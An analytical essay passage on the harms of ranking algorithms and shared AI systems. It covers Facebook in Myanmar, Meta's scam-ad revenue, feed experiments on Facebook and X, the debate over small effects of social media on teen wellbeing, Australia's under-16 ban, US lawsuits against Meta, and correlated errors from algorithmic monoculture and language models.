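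Other causes clearly contributed. Myanmar had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived. The New York Times reported in 2018 that the army had as many as 700 people running a covert propaganda operation on the site, and Reuters reported that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. The army would probably have attacked without help from a ranking formula. But the violence was so severe that even a small contribution to it would be a large harm. If hatred amplified by the feed caused just 1% of the expulsions, it would have driven out 7,000 people. No evidence yet shows whether 1% is too high or much too low.

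### Fifteen billion scam advertisements a day

Some figures exist for fraud because Meta made its own estimates. Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents and published its findings in November 2025 in a report that Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints. In December 2024 Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. That is an average of four or five for each of its slightly more than three billion daily users. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year, according to another document. Meta had also projected that all ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

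Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it included many legitimate ads, but he wouldn't give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Most of the 15 billion views don't lead to a fraud, because most people scroll past the ads. The revenue still gives a rough idea of the damage. Advertisers pay $7 billion a year for these ads, or about $1.30 per thousand shown, and fraudsters wouldn't keep paying that unless they took more from their victims. Unless many of the flagged ads were honest, victims probably lost well over $7 billion a year. Some would have lost money to other frauds anyway. But an internal review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's services than on Google, which suggests that stricter checks would have prevented some of the fraud rather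 than just moving it elsewhere.

Meta's ranking system matches ads to each user's interests, so someone who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more of them. This concentrates the failures on users who have already shown that they may fall for a scam.

Meta's software had flagged much of the fraud as suspicious, so its weakness explains only part of the problem. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged suspects more to advertise, to deter them, it said. If 100 advertisers are each 90% likely to be frauds, this rule keeps about 90 frauds on the service to avoid banning about ten honest businesses. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, though Stone denied that this was a hard limit.

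Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers is the best evidence that it could have done more. In December 2025 Horwitz and Engen Tham reported that a special team had cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

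### Do feeds change political attitudes?

Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Some people had suggested returning to such a feed, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, and critics of engagement ranking often say that it makes people more extreme, or at least makes them hate the other side. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that the chronological feed didn't detectably change users' political attitudes or polarization. They spent much less time on both platforms, where they saw more political and untrustworthy content, and they saw less uncivil content on Facebook.

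A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that their attitudes didn't change either.

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranking that users without the chronological feed saw, some of them designed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a September 2024 letter to *Science* in which five social scientists complained that the chronological feed study hadn't accounted for these changes. The study may therefore have compared a chronological feed with an unusually careful algorithm, which would make the ordinary algorithm look better than it was.

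Experiments on X have since found effects, though not all on the same outcome.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | From algorithmic to chronological | About three months | None detected |
| Facebook, 2020 | No reshared posts | Three months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | From chronological to algorithmic | Seven weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and news, no change in polarization |
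| X, 2023 | From algorithmic to chronological | Seven weeks | None detected |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts added | One week | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |

In a 2024 experiment later published in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 Democrats and Republicans install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they read. A language model scored each political post for eight kinds of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved high-scoring posts up or down. Participants rated the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The researchers compare the shift in ratings from each reordering to about three years of rising hostility in American politics.

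That comparison makes the effect sound better established than it is. The range for the warming effect is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the researchers measured it the day after the experiment ended, so it may have faded soon afterwards. Changes in anger and sadness showed up in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey at the end. The experiment is strong evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party, but it doesn't test X's own algorithm, because the researchers reordered the posts themselves.

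In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Those who switched also became less favourable to Ukraine's president. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift. Dislike of the other party didn't change.

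Switching the algorithm off changed nothing for people who had already been using it. The researchers think this is because people still saw posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced. It had shown them more conservative activists and fewer news outlets, and some people began following those activists. If the same thing happened on Facebook, turning its algorithm off in 2020 could have had no effect even if turning it on years earlier had a large one.

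This is the most convincing explanation so far of why the Meta experiments found no effect, but it rests on only about 1,200 participants who had started on the chronological feed. They had chosen it over the default, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effects also depend on what X chose to promote in 2023. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* that the effects are small by the usual conventions but emerged within seven weeks, while people have used such feeds for years. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing over those years or levels off.

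### How much of the harm is the ranking's?

A ranking formula does not write posts, buy ads or hold political views. Its share of the harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under some other arrangement, so the size of that share depends on which arrangement is used for comparison.

As an alternative, Milli and colleagues rebuilt each user's feed from the tweets that the user said they wanted to see. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Part of the demand for hostile posts therefore comes from users, and a feed that matched their stated preferences exactly would still include such posts. Milli and colleagues also cite research that found that YouTube viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions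 and outside links, not through the site's recommendations.

Comparing the algorithm with a chronological feed probably understates its effect, because the algorithm influences whom people follow, and so what their chronological feed contains. The comparison also leaves out how writers and politicians respond to the algorithm. If parties post angrier messages because those reach more people, the experiment's control group sees them too. In the same way, a trial that hid the college rankings O'Neil criticised from a few thousand families would have missed most of the damage the rankings did.

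Responsibility is easier to divide in the scam case than in Myanmar. Fraudsters wrote the ads, Meta's software delivered them to likely victims, and Meta's managers decided how certain they had to be before removing the ads and how much revenue they would give up to do so. In Myanmar the army bears most of the blame, and the ranking system's share is still unknown.

### Why it took years to find out

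Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on its effects in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in February 2026, ten years after the feed was introduced.

Small effects take a long time to establish because studies need huge samples to detect them. Reliably detecting a change of 0.39 points in turnout takes roughly 250,000 people in each group, and few people outside a platform company can recruit that many. Companies can also change their algorithms during an outside study without telling anyone. By the time researchers test a feed, most users have been on it for years, and if its effects persist, researchers cannot easily find out what those users would have thought without it.

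Users can't make up for this by reporting the problem. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience, though it had moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down the feeds of one group. Users notice fraud more easily, but in 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of users' valid reports about scammers messaging them.

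The companies often had better evidence than anyone else. Outsiders learned the weights behind the 2018 change more than three and a half years after Facebook adopted them, and learned of Meta's estimate of 15 billion scam ads a day almost a year after Meta made it. European law now requires the largest platforms to assess such risks and to open some of their data to approved researchers.

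## Can a tiny average effect on wellbeing be a large harm?

Facebook's voting reminder had a tiny average effect, but researchers credited it with hundreds of thousands of votes. Many parents and some psychologists suspect that social media affects young people's mental health in a similar way, making each only slightly unhappier but harming a great many in total. Other researchers think the effect is too small to matter, or that nobody has shown it exists. Since 2019 the two sides have argued largely over the same data.

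### The 0.4% finding

*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) investigates why researchers kept getting conflicting results from the same large surveys of teenagers. A survey with hundreds of questions lets a researcher choose which answers count as wellbeing, which count as technology use and what to adjust for, so there can be millions of ways to analyse it. Because these surveys have so many participants, even a trivial link will pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the press may report it as a discovery.

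The two psychologists ran thousands of defensible analyses on three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States, and looked at the whole range of results. This method is called specification curve analysis. Teenagers who used more digital technology reported lower wellbeing, but their technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. One of the researchers says in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* that knowing how long a teenager spends on devices would not help much in predicting how that teenager feels.

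They also compared technology with other parts of teenagers' lives. In one survey, bullying was linked to low wellbeing 4.3 times as strongly as technology was, and smoking marijuana 2.7 times as strongly. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as strong a link as technology. Sleep and breakfast had much stronger, positive links to wellbeing, according to Scientific American. Orben's thesis, *Improving Transparency*, includes the same analysis in one chapter and concludes that the effects are "probably too small to warrant policy change".

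Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, the psychologists best known for blaming smartphones and social media for the rise in teenage depression, disagreed. In *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) and elsewhere, they and their allies objected that Orben and Przybylski had lumped social media together with television and other screens, and girls together with boys. In *Social Media Is Riskier for Kids Than ‘Screen Time’*, Haidt, Twenge and Cummins compare this to testing whether sweets are bad for children using a definition of "sweets" that includes carrots and beets.

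Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues later ran their own specification curve analysis on social media alone (*Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls*, 2022). For girls, a one-SD increase in use was associated with mental health 0.11 to 0.24 SD lower in the typical analysis. That is two to four times the link that 0.4% implies, which suggests that the objection about lumping was fair. It doesn't show that social media caused the difference. Orben and Przybylski (2020) had replied to the original letter partly with another comparison to an ordinary habit, plotting wellbeing against time spent listening to music next to the same plot for technology.

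The critics also objected that the percentage of variation explained makes weak links look even weaker. It is the square of the correlation, which measures how closely two things move together on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 0.1 explains 1% of the variation, while a correlation of 0.2, which is twice as strong, explains 4%. The square root of 0.4% is 0.063, so a teenager who uses technology one SD more than average would typically have wellbeing 0.063 SD lower.

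Even when a link explains only 0.4% of the variation, the difference between groups can be large. In *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Yvonne Kelly and colleagues (2018) used one of the three surveys that Orben and Przybylski studied, and found that about twice as many heavy users of social media as non-users had clinical levels of depressive symptoms. Both findings can be true. Suppose that 5% of teenagers are heavy users, that they are on average 0.31 SD more distressed than the rest, and that doctors diagnose anyone more than 2 SD above the average of the rest. Heavy users are then diagnosed at about twice the rate of other teenagers, but heavy use explains only about 0.45% of the variation in distress, because few teenagers are heavy users and most of the differences between teenagers are unrelated to heavy use.

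### Rose's argument about whole populations

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the best-known reason to take small average effects seriously. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), he argued that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. His example was Down's syndrome. The risk rises steeply with the mother's age, but mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had most of the babies.

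In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), Rose and Simon Day compared 52 groups of people in 32 countries. Groups with higher average blood pressure had more people with dangerously high blood pressure, with a correlation of 0.85. The same was true of weight, alcohol intake and salt intake. Rose concluded that the people at the extreme belong to the same distribution as everyone else, and that a small shift in the whole distribution changes how many people are at the extreme.

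The same calculation applies to distress. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and doctors count anyone more than 2 SD above the average as ill, which is 2.28% of people. If everyone's distress rises by 0.1 SD, a change hardly anyone would notice, the threshold is 1.9 SD above the new average, and 2.87% of people are past it. In a population of 20 million young people, that is about 119,000 more cases, an increase of 26%.

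This result depends on everyone shifting by the same amount. The average can rise by the same 0.1 SD in other ways, with very different consequences.

| Who becomes more distressed | By how much | Share past the line | Extra cases in 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.1 SD | 2.87% | 119,000 |
| One person in ten, at random | 1 SD | 3.63% | 272,000 |
| Only the less distressed half | 0.2 SD | 2.28% | None |
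| Only the most distressed tenth | 1 SD | 10% | 1.5 million |

An average effect of 0.1 SD could therefore mean either no new illness or a disaster. Most studies of social media report the average but give much less detail about whose wellbeing changed. The last row is extreme, but the evidence on chatbots also suggests that vulnerable and heavy users face more risk than others.

Rose's sum also makes a smooth change look like a sudden one. Most of the 119,000 extra cases were already close to the line, and each got worse by only 0.1 SD, the same as everyone else. The total increase in distress is 20 million times 0.1 SD, with or without the line. The number of new cases matters beyond that total only if damage rises faster near the line, for instance if people there start to miss school or harm themselves. That is plausible for severe depression, but we can't tell from the bell curve whether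 it happens.

### Should small effects count by default?

For decades, psychologists used fixed rules of thumb to label effects small, medium or large, and tended to ignore the small ones. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argued that this was a mistake and that describing an effect by the share of variation it explains is misleading. They discussed the psychologist Robert Abelson's calculation that a baseball player's skill explains about a third of one percent of the variation in whether he gets a hit in a single turn at bat. That is less than Orben and Przybylski's 0.4%, yet over a season of several hundred turns, the better batter gets many more hits. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022), in *Small Effects*, went further, arguing that most human behaviour has many weak causes, so a science that rewards only large effects will publish exaggerated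 ones.

Anvari, Kievit and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable*, agreed that small effects can matter but objected to assuming that they do. They want anyone who claims a small effect will add up to give a reason that others can check. Orben and Przybylski were co-authors, so the paper continues the dispute over teenagers' wellbeing as well as one over method.

The effect of a baseball player's batting skill adds up because it helps him each time he bats and his earlier hits still count. The effect of social media might add up in the same way, if each month of unflattering comparison makes a girl think a little worse of herself than the month before. Or she might get used to it after a few weeks, and the effect would stay as small as it was at first, however many years she used social media. No experiment has followed people for long enough to find out.

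A more basic reason to distrust a small correlation is that something else can easily produce it. Suppose that conflict at home correlates at 0.25 with heavy technology use and at 0.25 with low wellbeing, and that technology itself has no effect. Conflict alone would create a correlation of 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625, between technology use and low wellbeing. Squared, that is about 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, the same figure that Orben and Przybylski found. An association that small could reflect a real harm spread across millions of teenagers, or no harm at all. Adjusting for conflict helps, but only if the survey measured it well.

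### What happened when Facebook arrived

Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages until September 2006, when it opened to the public. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this gradual spread as a natural experiment, comparing changes in answers to a national student health survey at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it.

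After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 SD, which the researchers put at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Relative to earlier levels, the share of students reporting severe depression rose by about 7% and the share reporting an anxiety disorder by about 20%. Rose's calculation, with a cutoff at 2 SD, would predict that a shift of that size raises the share of people past the cutoff by 22%. The anxiety figure is close to this and the depression figure isn't, but the comparison is loose because the cutoff for each condition may not be at 2 SD.

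The study measures the effect of Facebook on a whole campus, including students who never joined but whose friends did. That is the right comparison for Rose's argument about whole populations. The main risk is that mental health was already changing differently at the colleges that got Facebook early, which tended to be more selective. The study is also weak evidence about the present, because students in 2005 used a website without a ranked feed, mostly on computers, and were older than the children in today's dispute.

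### What happens when people leave

Experiments can randomly assign people to stop using social media, which removes the problem of hidden causes. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues studied about 1,700 American adults who were willing to leave Facebook for $102, and paid some of them to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They became less well informed about the news and less polarised, and their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

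A larger version followed as part of the research on the 2020 election that academics ran with Meta. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for only the first week.

| Study | What changed | Effect on mental health or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook arrived at a college | 0.085 SD worse |
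| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 experiment | About 1,700 Facebook users, four weeks off | 0.09 SD better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 experiment | 19,857 Facebook users, six weeks off instead of one | 0.060 SD better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 experiment | 15,585 Instagram users, six weeks off instead of one | 0.041 SD better |

If a shift of 0.041 SD applied evenly to 20 million people, about 42,000 of them would drop back below a line at 2 SD. With a shift of 0.060 SD, about 61,000 would. But the effects seem uneven. In an exploratory analysis, people over 35 accounted for the benefit of leaving Facebook, and women under 25 for the benefit of leaving Instagram.

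These experiments, which included no children, may have overestimated or underestimated the benefit of leaving social media. Participants knew that they had left, and many people expect a break from social media to do them good, so some may have reported feeling better for that reason. The last weeks of an American election may also be an unusually good time to be away from Facebook. On the other hand, someone who leaves alone still has friends who organise things on Instagram. If they all left together, the benefit could be larger, because nobody would be missing out.

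Reviews of such experiments disagree about the overall effect. Christopher Ferguson (2024), in *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health*, pooled 27 of them and found an average effect of 0.088 SD, which was not significantly different from zero. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, found an improvement in wellbeing of 0.17 SD across 32 trials. Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of complete abstinence and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. An earlier review of surveys and other studies by Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues (2021), *Like This Meta-Analysis*, concluded that screen media play little role in mental health problems.

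Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch object that Ferguson pools breaks of a few days or less, when heavy users may feel withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks. They are right that this matters, but Ferguson's 0.088 SD is almost the same as the effect Braghieri and Allcott found and called harm. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an effect of nearly 0.1 SD deserves attention, and less about the size of the effect than the headlines suggest.

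### Haidt and Rausch against Odgers

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers since the early 2010s. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in a *Nature* review that the evidence doesn't support this claim, and pointed to other possible causes, including economic hardship, violence and the opioid epidemic.

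Haidt and Odgers disagree in particular about whether heavy social media use or teenagers' problems come first. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, describes both positions. Haidt proposes that social pressure and addictive design draw some teenagers, especially girls, into heavy use, which then raises their risk of depression. Odgers holds that young people who already have problems use social media more. Both can be true of the same girl, who may scroll because she is unhappy and become unhappier as she scrolls. If so, the harm falls mainly on people who were already near the threshold, as in the last row of the table above, and the average effect could stay small.

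Vuorre and colleagues, who include Orben and Przybylski, point out that earlier media raised similar worries. Critics once blamed dime novels, and later radio dramas, for mania and risk taking. Those fears were mistaken, which is a reason for caution about new ones but isn't evidence about Instagram. Vuorre and colleagues found that the link between technology use and depression had weakened over a decade, while the link between social media and emotional problems had grown stronger.

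Haidt and Rausch restated their case in the *World Happiness Report 2026*. They ask separately whether social media is safe for young people and whether it explains the rise in teenage mental illness. They conclude that it is unsafe, and that the harm is on a large enough scale to have changed the figures for whole populations.

An effect can be a large harm in total and still explain little of the rise in teenage depression. In the US government's yearly survey of drug use and health, about 8% of Americans aged 12 to 17 reported an episode of major depression in 2010, and about 20% did in 2021. A shift of 0.1 SD in everyone would have raised the rate from 8% to about 9.6%, roughly an eighth of the increase. To explain all of it, social media would have to shift everyone by more than 0.5 SD, several times what any of the experiments found. Haidt could argue that experiments on single users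 miss what happens when a whole generation moves its social life online. The college study was designed to detect that kind of effect and found 0.085 SD, though it studied an early and much less absorbing version of Facebook.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia has tried something closer to a whole generation leaving social media. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The rule doesn't penalise children or parents. Within days, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026), an article in the church magazine *Insights*.

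The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the rule began and again about three months after. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the changes between the two surveys.

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
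| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who said most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and wellbeing didn't change. Most of the children (65.4%) said the rule had had no effect on them, while 19.9% reported a bad effect and 11.5% a good one. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, which was the most common reason for still having one. Children also used messaging services and online games more often than before.

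A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents, published in the *BMJ*, found much the same. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, and that 15–19% said they had used a fake account. Opponents of the rule can fairly say that it hasn't yet kept many children off social media, but for the same reason the unchanged wellbeing scores are almost no evidence about whether social media harms children.

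If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.1 SD, the average would rise by about 0.01 SD, because the share of children with accounts fell by about ten percentage points. The significant changes in average scores in the eSafety report ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 SD. The survey was therefore far too small to detect the improvement that supporters could reasonably expect, or an equally small worsening. It also had no comparison group of Australian children without the rule. One of the few offline changes it found, more homework, probably appeared because the first survey ran into the summer holidays.

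The regulator makes Rose's argument in its notes to readers, saying that "even small effects can represent meaningful change when experienced across large numbers". That's true if the effects are real, and Anvari's demand for a checkable reason applies to governments as well as to psychologists. It also applies to side effects, the most noticeable of which so far is that parents know less about what their children do online.

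Australia's under-16 social media ban remains popular. Pew Research Center's *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey in which 82% of Australian adults supported restricting children's access. In Reuters' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*, Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, compared the ban to the minimum drinking age, which people also break. The government has since doubled the maximum fine for platforms that don't comply. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports that a teenager, Noah Jones, is a witness in a High Court challenge arguing that the ban violates the right to political communication. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) said in October that the court would hear the legal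 challenges in November.

On 25 November 2026 the Australian parliament passed a wider law that gives online services a duty to prevent harm to their users. Social media companies will have to keep under-16s away from features such as recommendations and endless feeds, according to Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026). The law could take effect from December 2027. Targeting features may work better than targeting accounts, since many children watch without logging in. It may also help researchers begin to separate the effect of the feed from the effect of talking to friends online.

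### The American trials

While psychologists argued about social media's average effects, American juries considered its effects on particular children. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had started watching YouTube at six. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, according to KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms.

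Kaley's lawyers blamed design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Jurors had to ignore the content she saw, because American law shields companies from liability for what users post. Meta argued that her troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. But her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The 70% is Meta's share of the blame compared with YouTube's, not the share of her depression that Meta caused.

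The verdict doesn't contradict Orben and Przybylski. Social media could badly harm one teenager in a hundred and leave the average almost unchanged, and a court would be right to compensate that teenager. As with the lawsuits over ChatGPT, one verdict can't show how many other teenagers have been harmed. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

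In the next trial, which was about the population as a whole, the attorneys general of most US states accused Meta of designing its platforms to addict children and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta settled on 26 August 2026. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* puts the settlement at up to $18 billion over ten years, about 30% of which Meta owes only if its competitors adopt similar protections and pay a matching sum. Because the case settled, no court decided how much harm Meta had done to the states' teenagers, and the settlement amount is not an estimate of that harm.

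The terms apply to users aged 13 to 17. They include a limit of two hours a day, no access between midnight and 6am, hidden like counts and the option of a chronological feed. The feed ranked by Meta's software remains the default, and endless scrolling is still allowed. The time limit should help the heaviest users most, and they are also the most likely to be suffering, so it could prevent more illness than you would expect from a small change in average use. It would help less if unhappy teenagers spent the extra hours on another app.

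According to Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, Florida rejected the deal as too small and plans to go to trial. The article cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 injury cases still pending against the four largest companies. The settlement also pays for an independent foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing (News Anyway, *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty*, 2026). If Meta keeps its old settings in Florida, the foundation's researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in other states, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not have it yet.

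## What changes when every user meets the same model?

We can't tell from an average failure rate whether failures come a few at a time or all at once, just as we can tell little from the average effect of social media about which teenagers it hurts.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion interactions a day, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. It will fail about 1,000 times a day, with a standard deviation of about 32. Suppose instead that the interactions share one flaw, which has a one-in-a-million chance each day of making them all fail. The average is still 1,000 failures a day, but the count on any day is either zero or a billion.

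| How failures occur | Most days | A bad day | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each interaction fails independently | About 1,000 | About 1,100 (one day in 1,000) | 1,000 |
| A shared flaw strikes one interaction in 1,000 | 0 | 1 million (one day in 1,000) | 1,000 |
| A shared flaw strikes every interaction | 0 | 1 billion (one day in a million) | 1,000 |

Failures are correlated when they occur together because many users depend on the same model or update. A company that watched the second product for a year would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures, and could easily conclude that the product was safer than the first.

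Very little correlation is enough to change the picture. If *n* is the number of interactions, *p* the failure rate and *r* the correlation between any two interactions, the typical spread around the average is:

**spread = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))**

Raising *r* from zero to one in a million increases the spread from 32 to about 1,000, which is as large as the average.

The clustering matters because the people who deal with the damage have limited capacity. Hospitals around the world could treat 1,000 extra patients a day who had followed bad medical advice, but they couldn't treat a million in one day. But a million failures in a day are much easier to notice than 1,000.

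### When a better algorithm produces worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field if all the farmers plant the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can also do damage under ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

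In the model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Suppose there are three applicants and only one is good. Each firm's managers rank the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 25% and third 15%. A vendor's algorithm does better, at 65%, 23% and 12%, but it gives both firms the same list. The table shows how often a firm hires the good applicant.

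| | Other firm uses its managers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its managers | 44.5% | 42.7% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.8% | 44.0% |

Each of the two firms does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each then hires the good applicant 44.0% of the time, slightly less often than when both relied on their managers. When the algorithm's first choice is wrong, the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, whereas its own managers would have judged the applicants independently.

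The loss in this example is only half a percentage point, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time and second 20%. Later papers also find limits to the problem. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much overall welfare a hiring market can lose and finds no grave risk in the markets it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can combine several algorithms. In its simulations, firms that shared such a combination did best, firms that used different algorithms came a close second, and firms that shared a single algorithm were further behind.

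### Rejected by everyone

These results concern the average quality of hires, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at applicants whom every employer rejects. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly reject 1 applicant in 1,000, but if they use the same system, all three wrongly reject 100 in 1,000. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so auditing the employers one at a time would not reveal the difference.

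One way to measure the problem is to divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share you would expect if the failures were independent. In this example, the ratio rises from 1 to 100.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that employers often share systems because few can afford to build their own. Bommasani and colleagues cite the hiring company HireVue, which said in 2021 that it had 700 corporate customers, including over 30% of the Fortune 100.

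They then tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people. Using German credit records and US census data, they trained groups of models on either the same people's records or different people's records from the same source. Sharing the records generally made the models more likely to fail the same individuals, although their error rates were nearly identical. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it.

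Tests of sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results. On celebrity photos, models adapted from the same foundation model were less likely to fail on the same faces than models trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of the small photo collection.

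*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which language models scored real résumés and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms picked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for all of the jobs.

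In the study, firms competing for the same applicants made the worst hires when they all used the same model. But the applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better, because several firms wanted them. Firms hired best when they used the newest models from different AI companies. Those models shared more mistakes than randomly selected models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

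### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If chatbots from different companies failed independently, a user could catch most errors by asking a second one. Several studies have tested how independent their failures are. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 questions whose answers were already known. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two replies was better.

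| Study | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer | 60% | 33% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models, harder questions | Same | 42% | 13% by chance |
| Spiro | Correlation between two models' forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters |
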